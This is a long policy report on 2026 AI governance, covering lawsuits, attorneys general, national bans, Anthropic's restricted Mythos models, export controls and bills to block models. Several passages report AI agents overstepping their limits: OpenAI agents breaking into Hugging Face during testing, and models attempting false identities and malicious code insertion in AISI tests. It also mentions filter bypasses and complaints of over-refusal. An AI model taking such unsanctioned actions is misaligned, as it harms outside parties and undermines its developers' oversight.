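Better checking would not resolve Gallagher's objection, because the companies would still write the standards. She points to American accounting, where a federal regulator oversees a specialist non-profit board that writes the rules. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a comparable system for AI, in which the government would set the results it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Gallagher also quotes an opposing view from the writer Dean Ball, who argues that policymakers cannot define the best standards while the technology is changing so quickly. Specialist bodies would partly meet his concern, since they could revise a technical standard without new legislation.

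California is moving towards outside standards. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. A state report in November, on which Hadfield advised, went further. It recommends that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and release, expand incident reporting, and have emergency powers to shut models down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

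Legislators introduced bills on 7 December, including AB 1 and SB 27. AB 1 would build on SB 53 and, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *RTFB*, bring it "closer to what it should have been in the first place". SB 27 would limit how fast companies use AI to develop more capable AI.

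## Lawsuits, attorneys general and national bans

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI rests on two state laws much older than frontier AI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites a law against unfair business practices and another that lets officials act against public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Elsewhere, families and officials have used product liability, consumer protection, charity law and internet regulation against AI companies. None of these laws contains a compute or capability threshold. They are triggered by a death, a misleading claim, a corporate deal or an illegal image.

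### Suits over the deaths of minors

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company on 22 October 2024. The same day, the company introduced measures to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025). The ban took effect on 25 November.

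The company must have prepared the first changes before the suit arrived, though it may have known that one was coming. The ban came much later, after other causes had time to build up. A federal judge let most of the Setzer case proceed in May 2025, and more families sued. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, demanded information about companion chatbots from Character.AI and six other companies. California passed a law on these chatbots in October, and two senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before Character.AI announced its ban. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* attributes the ban to political pressure and news reports. The lawsuits contributed to both, so they probably mattered, but nobody can say whether they would have been enough alone.

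Character.AI lost some business because of the ban, but kept most of it. Its chief executive said that fewer than 10 percent of its about 20 million monthly users gave their age as under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That is fewer than two million people, although children often lie about their age. So the ban works only as well as the company's age checks, and people were already questioning those, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

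OpenAI moved faster after it was sued. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI published a promise to do better the same day (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*). It announced parental controls seven days after the suit and launched them 34 days after it, on 29 September. Parents who link their account to their child's can reduce sensitive content, set hours of use and receive a warning if the child seems to be in distress.

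*OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI said, when it announced the controls, that work on them was already under way. That is plausible, since five weeks is a short time to design and test such a product from scratch. There had also been other reports of heavy users coming to harm, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI to Bring Parental Controls in ChatGPT After Teen's Suicide* (2025) mentions growing scrutiny from regulators. The suit therefore explains the timing of the controls better than their existence. The controls were also a smaller concession than Character.AI's ban, because teenagers could go on using ChatGPT and parents had to set the controls up.

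Pressure on OpenAI grew in 2026. In June, Florida became the first state to sue it, and 42 state attorneys general began an investigation days after the company filed confidentially to go public (Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Meta settled with the states over children's safety the same month, for $18 billion according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. A settlement that large would worry any company with young users, even one that wasn't a defendant.

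### The price of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. State law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in his state, ran his own investigation.

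OpenAI gave up the original plan on 5 May 2025, 208 days after the Delaware review opened, and instead proposed a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October. The next day, 384 days after her review opened, Jennings announced that she would not object.

The conditions included these:

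- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require safeguards and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.
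- Within a year, at least two directors of the nonprofit, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board.

The second condition is unusual because the committee may act even when no capability threshold has been crossed, which is useful if the tests have missed something. However, the committee never has to use this power, and the power was not new. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) traces the committee's authority to a board decision of 15 September 2024, 24 days before the Delaware review began.

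The attorneys general added some protection against the committee's quiet removal. OpenAI must give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a contract must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety decisions. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

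The nonprofit's continued control is the clearest effect of any lever in these four episodes. OpenAI had wanted something else but changed course while two attorneys general who could take it to court were reviewing its plan. Delaware credits "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general, and OpenAI cited its talks with them. OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from Elon Musk to stop the conversion and a campaign against it by former employees. But the campaigners were largely asking the attorneys general to act, so their influence came largely through those officials.

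It is much less clear that the new structure has changed any decision about a model. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had ever seen it impose its values on the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, reports that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The second of these, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined on 9 September 2026, less than two months before the deadline.

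OpenAI delayed a model later that month, but Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes this to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, so the delay is weak evidence for the committee's influence. A power to halt releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, because it happened during a test. The committee's remit also covers safety practices in development, so it could have demanded a more secure testing environment, but it is not publicly known whether it tried.

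Both attorneys general have since taken further action against the company. Bonta, who had reserved his rights in the agreement, sued over the hack. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings had served an investigative subpoena. By then they could no longer block the transaction and had only the slower tools they could use against any other company.

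### Grok and the countries that blocked it

In late December 2025, X, the social network owned by xAI, let users edit pictures on the site with xAI's chatbot, Grok. People quickly used it to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. On 2 January 2026, India's government demanded that X deal with the problem. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers.

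Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Bonta opened an investigation in California on 14 January. That day, twelve days after India's demand and four days after the first national block, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

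The restriction to subscribers came before the blocks, so they cannot explain it. Press coverage was a more likely cause, as it was intense, and so were politicians' requests that Apple and Google remove the apps from their stores, since removal would have hurt X far more than losing Indonesia. Advertisers are a less likely cause, because no large new boycott is known to have preceded the change. Investors also seem not to have minded much, since xAI announced on 6 January, while the images were spreading, that it had raised $20 billion.

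Part of X's announcement applied a restriction country by country, which suggests that the law played a role. A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to do this, because the embarrassment was worldwide. Malaysia and Indonesia then restored access, on 23 January and 1 February, after receiving assurances about safeguards.

Italy had used the same method in 2023, when its data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there. OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check, and the service returned about four weeks later. In both cases the company could regain a market by making a limited change. Grok still produced sexualised pictures of people in some of the tests Reuters ran after the new limits, even when reporters said that the subjects had not consented.

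### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The fourth episode has no outcome yet. The FTC began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into outside systems, and the inquiry became public on 30 September (Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Fourteen days later, the agency sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. Twelve days after that, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

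The marketing materials matter because the FTC polices "unfair or deceptive" practices and has no general power over dangerous technology. To prove deception, it would compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. "Likely to cause" lets the agency act before anyone is hurt. But the owners of a hacked server may not count as the developer's consumers, so the FTC may find it easier to prove that a promise was misleading than that an unsafe test was unfair.

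If the FTC wins or settles, the result could affect the models themselves. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition software that it had built with users' pictures. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies selling shares routinely give warnings of this kind about what might happen.

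No change at either company can yet be attributed to the FTC. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models before the FTC's inquiry became public. If the companies now report incidents faster, the more likely cause is a White House task force that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson helps lead. The task force announced in October that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately.

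### Why old laws can move a new industry

Unlike pledges and safety frameworks, these measures have the advantage that someone other than the company decides when to use them. Jennings didn't need OpenAI to agree that it had crossed a threshold, and the Raine family could sue without an expert panel first finding that ChatGPT was dangerous. A child's death also gives judges, newspapers and legislatures the same concrete facts to respond to, and a company finds it hard to dismiss harm to a named family as speculative.

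The other advantage is that officials could withhold something the company wanted soon. OpenAI needed its restructuring to attract investment, and Fortune (2025) called the attorneys general's consent a "critical regulatory hurdle". X wanted its users back. A company can more easily put off thinking about a fine that would come after years of litigation. This leverage probably explains why the restructuring produced the most detailed commitments. Such commitments are probably rare because a developer seldom needs an attorney general's consent.

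The changes were limited, though, and none of these measures is known to have led a company to abandon a frontier model.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Someone who sues for damages normally has to show an injury and connect it to the defendant. Nobody has been injured before an AI-assisted pandemic happens, and afterwards it may be hard to prove which model helped. Lawsuits may also deter too little when a developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has assets of $500 billion and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million because it cannot pay more than it has. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth well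 over its cost to everyone else.

National blocks have a similar limit. Indonesia could partly protect its residents from Grok's images by cutting off access, but it could not protect them from a pathogen that somebody designed with a model in another country.

States are now trying to use consumer law before a disaster happens. In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails while its case continues (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. They mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, but they also cite the break-ins, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the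 safeguards work. It also seeks a ban on models that can improve themselves until the company shows that they will act in line with human values (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

These requests go far beyond age limits, and no court is known to have granted either state's request. They also don't define a threshold, so a judge would have to set one. Because AI already writes much of the code at leading developers, the court would have to decide how much help counts as a model improving itself. It would also have to decide what evidence would show that the model's values were acceptable. OpenAI replied to Florida that policy should "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). That reply is self-interested, but an order against OpenAI would leave its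 rivals free to continue.

Like SB 53's fines, suits over misleading claims give companies a reason to promise less. Florida's attorney general told OpenAI, "Stop calling it safe." If OpenAI did only that, its customers would be better informed, but its models would be just as dangerous.

### Insurers and investors

Defenders of liability can answer that it influences companies long before a judgment, and even before any harm has happened. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for careless practices and refuse cover without certain safeguards. Investors have a similar reason to ask about lawsuits before they buy shares.

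The evidence on insurers is discouraging so far. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle possible claims, because insurers were reluctant to provide enough cover. A month later it reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from policies for businesses. Insurers have no reason to inspect risks they exclude. Governments could make cover compulsory, as many do for nuclear plants, but insurers would still need a way to estimate the risk.

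There is more evidence of pressure from investors, at least on what companies disclose. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reports that states issued a subpoena as OpenAI prepared to sell shares. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company pitched its own offering to investors. Both companies then had strong reasons to avoid new scandals. But neither is known to have withheld a model because shareholders feared liability, and xAI's $20 billion suggests that investors may tolerate considerable legal trouble if they expect large profits.

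Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts use smaller accidents to address the risk of disasters whose damages a developer could not pay. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages that reflect the larger disaster. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a candidate, since California alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part for about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. A court would still have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and American law generally limits punitive damages to a modest multiple of the actual harm.

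## Claude Mythos: a dangerous capability found before release

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because tests had shown that the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic acted before the public could misuse the model, whereas most lawsuits come only after someone has been hurt.

### What the tests found

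Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results on two standard tests. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking-competition puzzles that Anthropic used from the Cybench collection in every one of ten trials. In CyberGym, a model tries to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from short descriptions. Mythos Preview scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The perfect Cybench score mainly shows that the puzzles have become too easy, so Anthropic relied more on attacks against real software.

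One of these tests used the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had helped find flaws in it, but had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then gave several models the crashes Opus 4.6 discovered and asked them to build an attack that would run their own code. Mythos Preview could do this with four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could do it with one, and only some of the time. The test left out several of the browser's defences, so success did not amount to a complete attack on a Firefox user.

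The most alarming evidence came from real software rather than benchmarks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

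In outside testing, an early version of the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done this. But it could not complete a similar exercise on industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. The simulated networks had no active defenders. The results suggest that the model could break into small, weakly protected company networks by itself, but they are weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

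### Giving defenders a head start

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would share Mythos Preview only with selected organisations, and only for cybersecurity. Eleven companies and foundations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to repair the flaws before attackers had a tool that found them as easily.

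By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the slow part was checking, reporting and fixing the flaws the model found. The 10,000 figure therefore does not show how much safer software had become, because a known flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

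The head start was also short. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra.

### No threshold required it

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, so the policy would have let it release the model to everyone.

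The policy required Anthropic to explain how a much more capable model changed its view of the risks. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed its own deadline for this. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, after many partners had been using the model for several weeks.

No law is known to have forced the decision either. The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until August.

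The lack of a rule mattered again when Anthropic relaxed the restriction. On 2 June it wrote that safeguards strong enough for a general release did not exist at Anthropic or, as far as it knew, anywhere else. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public and called the new safeguards robust enough. Both statements could be true if the final tests finished that week, and Anthropic says it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch. But it had published no standard that the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders could not tell what had changed between the two statements.

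### One model, two products

In June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, or almost anything in biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 came without the hacking filters, and at first only the existing cybersecurity partners could use it.

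This lets a company sell most of what a model can do and hold back the dangerous part, but it makes public safety depend on the filters. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the filters for more than 1,000 hours, and they did not find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible and that it aims to make them slow and expensive. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks.

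The arrangement has lasted. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar programme for life scientists. But customers have pushed for looser filters. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic updated both products in September partly because users complained that the model refused legitimate requests.

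OpenAI similarly restricted Astra after the model crossed a cyber threshold in the company's framework. Anthropic had no such threshold when it restricted Mythos, so a company evidently does not need a written rule to hold back a model, though a rule does oblige it to explain itself if it releases the model without restrictions. It is less clear whether Google has restricted a comparable model.

### The executive order of June 2026

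The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation, but Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the restricted release of Mythos alarmed Washington and helped persuade the White House to back some safety measures. In an early draft of an executive order, the White House would have asked developers for 90 days of access to new models. It withdrew the draft after David Sacks urged the president to reconsider, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The order Trump signed on 2 June shortened the requested access to 30 days.

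The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify.

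The second is a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. This closely resembles what Anthropic improvised in April, but gives the government access first.

Unlike the companies' own frameworks, the order has a capability threshold set by the government. But a developer whose model crosses it doesn't have to do anything. This part of the order explicitly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not meet it by being able to help someone make a pathogen. Because the measurements are classified, the public can't check whether the NSA has set the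 threshold sensibly. The rules of the voluntary framework agreed in August are also private.

The order gives a minor part to the agency with the most relevant experience, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the Commerce Department. CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, though the department later took down the announcement, as CIO Dive reported. The order does not name CAISI and requires the lead agencies only to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through CAISI's parent institute. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected the new testing to build on CAISI's work, since much of the government's expertise is there.

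### Eighteen days of export controls

Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, but ten days later, on 12 June, his Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

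Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the ban to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

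This is unusually clear evidence that a government changed a model's safeguards. The new filter followed within weeks, made the product worse for paying customers, and had no obvious commercial purpose beyond getting the product back on sale. The gain in safety is much more doubtful if weaker models could do the same thing, though that finding comes from the company that wanted the ban lifted.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law. Amodei had called for such a power two days before the ban. Investors who spoke to Axios for *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) also wanted fixed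 rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* partly defends the government. Anthropic had itself judged the unfiltered model too dangerous to release, so if the filters were easy to bypass, officials had reason to worry about Fable too. That justifies looking into the report quickly, but it is a weaker justification for banning every foreign user before Anthropic had seen the government's evidence in writing.

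The episode made the voluntary framework look less optional to other developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already described the order as having "mandatory implications". A company that declines to show a model to officials now knows that officials can shut that model down at a few hours' notice. After the ban, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

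### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic said it made the April decision because the model was dangerous, and this is the simplest explanation. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the model with GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 out of a general worry about machine-written text. The threat from Mythos was specific, because a general release would have let anyone with a credit card buy attacks on most of the world's software. The design of the programme fits Anthropic's explanation well, since the company chose partners who could repair important software, restricted them to security work and told developers about the flaws.

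Fear of regulation or lawsuits may have contributed to Anthropic's decision. A wave of break-ins enabled by a newly released model would have led to both, and Anthropic was already discussing the model's abilities with American officials. But no public document shows that legal risk drove the decision, and the executive order and the export controls came too late to have caused it.

Limited computing capacity is another plausible factor. Once partners' credits ran out, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice what it later charged for Fable, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. When Fable launched, Anthropic warned that it might have to remove Fable from subscriptions for lack of capacity. That launch also shows that when capacity is short, Anthropic sells the model to everyone and limits how much they can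 use. A shortage of chips would not explain why Anthropic gave a bank or a browser maker access to Mythos Preview but not an ordinary paying customer.

Holding the model back also had commercial benefits. Anthropic told the world that it had the most powerful hacking model, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* observed that the announcement put the company in the middle of the cybersecurity industry. Dozens of the largest buyers of software began to depend on Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* notes that both companies have issued grave warnings while releasing larger models and preparing to sell shares. Still, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of sales to the general public while rivals were catching up, and it could have had most of the publicity by releasing the model.

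Anthropic wrote that the decision was "largely" due to the model's cyber abilities, so there may have been other reasons. The model's danger best explains who got access and on what terms. Capacity and commercial advantage probably made the decision easier, which is a reason to doubt that a company would show the same restraint when it had more to lose.

### The pause of November 2026, and the models nobody outside can use

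Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He listed the pause among Anthropic's voluntary actions, alongside a delay in training. Fable 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier, stayed on sale. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic is giving up, because it has not said which release it postponed. The company will again decide for itself when the filters are good enough.

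The pause does not stop Anthropic from using new models itself, and neither did the April restriction. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model was likely to damage its internal systems, its first such review. Staff then used the model heavily for programming and generating data, and those surveyed estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive as they were without AI.

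By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was making heavy use of an unreleased successor that was somewhat better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks and that it had no plans to sell. Anthropic replied that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release.

Keeping a model inside the company protects against misuse by outsiders, because the only users are employees the company can monitor. It protects much less against a model that misbehaves on its own. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during tests, when no release rule applied. In its own cyber tests, the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create false identities online and to slip malicious code into an open-source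 project (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

People inside the companies are worried about this. Marks, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that developers still have no reliable way to align their models (Fortune (2026)). According to Marks, companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In August, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the break-in at Hugging Face had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling up models safely. That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended slowing Astra by saying the company had always promised to act if abilities outpaced safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, said that its most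 capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

Keeping future frontier models internal would protect the public from misuse, but companies would still be using their most capable and least understood systems to write code and help build the next ones. The executive order would do little about this, because it gives the government 30 days of access only when a release is planned. A developer may ask the NSA to assess a model it intends to keep internal, but otherwise the order gives the government no access to that model.

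## Proposals to let a government block a model

The June executive order left companies free to release any model. The export controls that stopped Fable and Mythos for 18 days followed no settled procedure. During 2026, legislators, state officials and two leading developers proposed more formal procedures for dealing with a dangerous model. The proposals differ on who must prove the danger, who decides, and whether the model stays available during a dispute.

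### Going to court first

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals written mainly for Congress. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the companies' unredacted reports and publish a review.

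Anthropic then offers legislators several options for stopping unsafe models. Under one of them, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The company has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

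The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Only the finding of catastrophic risk requires showing that a model is dangerous. The other violations concern missing or unreliable evidence, and it is much easier to prove these than to prove that a model will cause a pandemic. For example, a company that never commissioned an evaluation could lose the right to release its next model, regardless of that model's capabilities.

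Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power. Congress could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, or require it to sue for every remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might be allowed to impose temporary limits that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department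 would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government would have to show the court that the risk was imminent.

Anthropic said the bill represented its June proposals. The draft takes the same general approach but adopts the options that restrain the government most. It also seems to drop the power to block a release because an evaluation is missing or unreliable.

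### Stopping the model first

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce block a model before any hearing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

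Each of these very large companies would have to hire an independent, government-licensed evaluator to judge whether its safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. The acceptable risk would therefore depend on the benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model should bring $50 billion in benefits but might contribute to a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If the chance of the pandemic is 0.1 percent, the expected cost is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 percent, the expected cost is $100 billion and the model fails, though one with $200 billion in benefits would pass. The evaluator would also need to estimate that probability, and Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biological weapons to do so.

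If the evaluator decides that a model fails this standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral. The procedure has two stages:

- **Provisional order.** On a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
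- **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding based on the facts. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

The company would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. If both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A federal court in Washington could then review that order but overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

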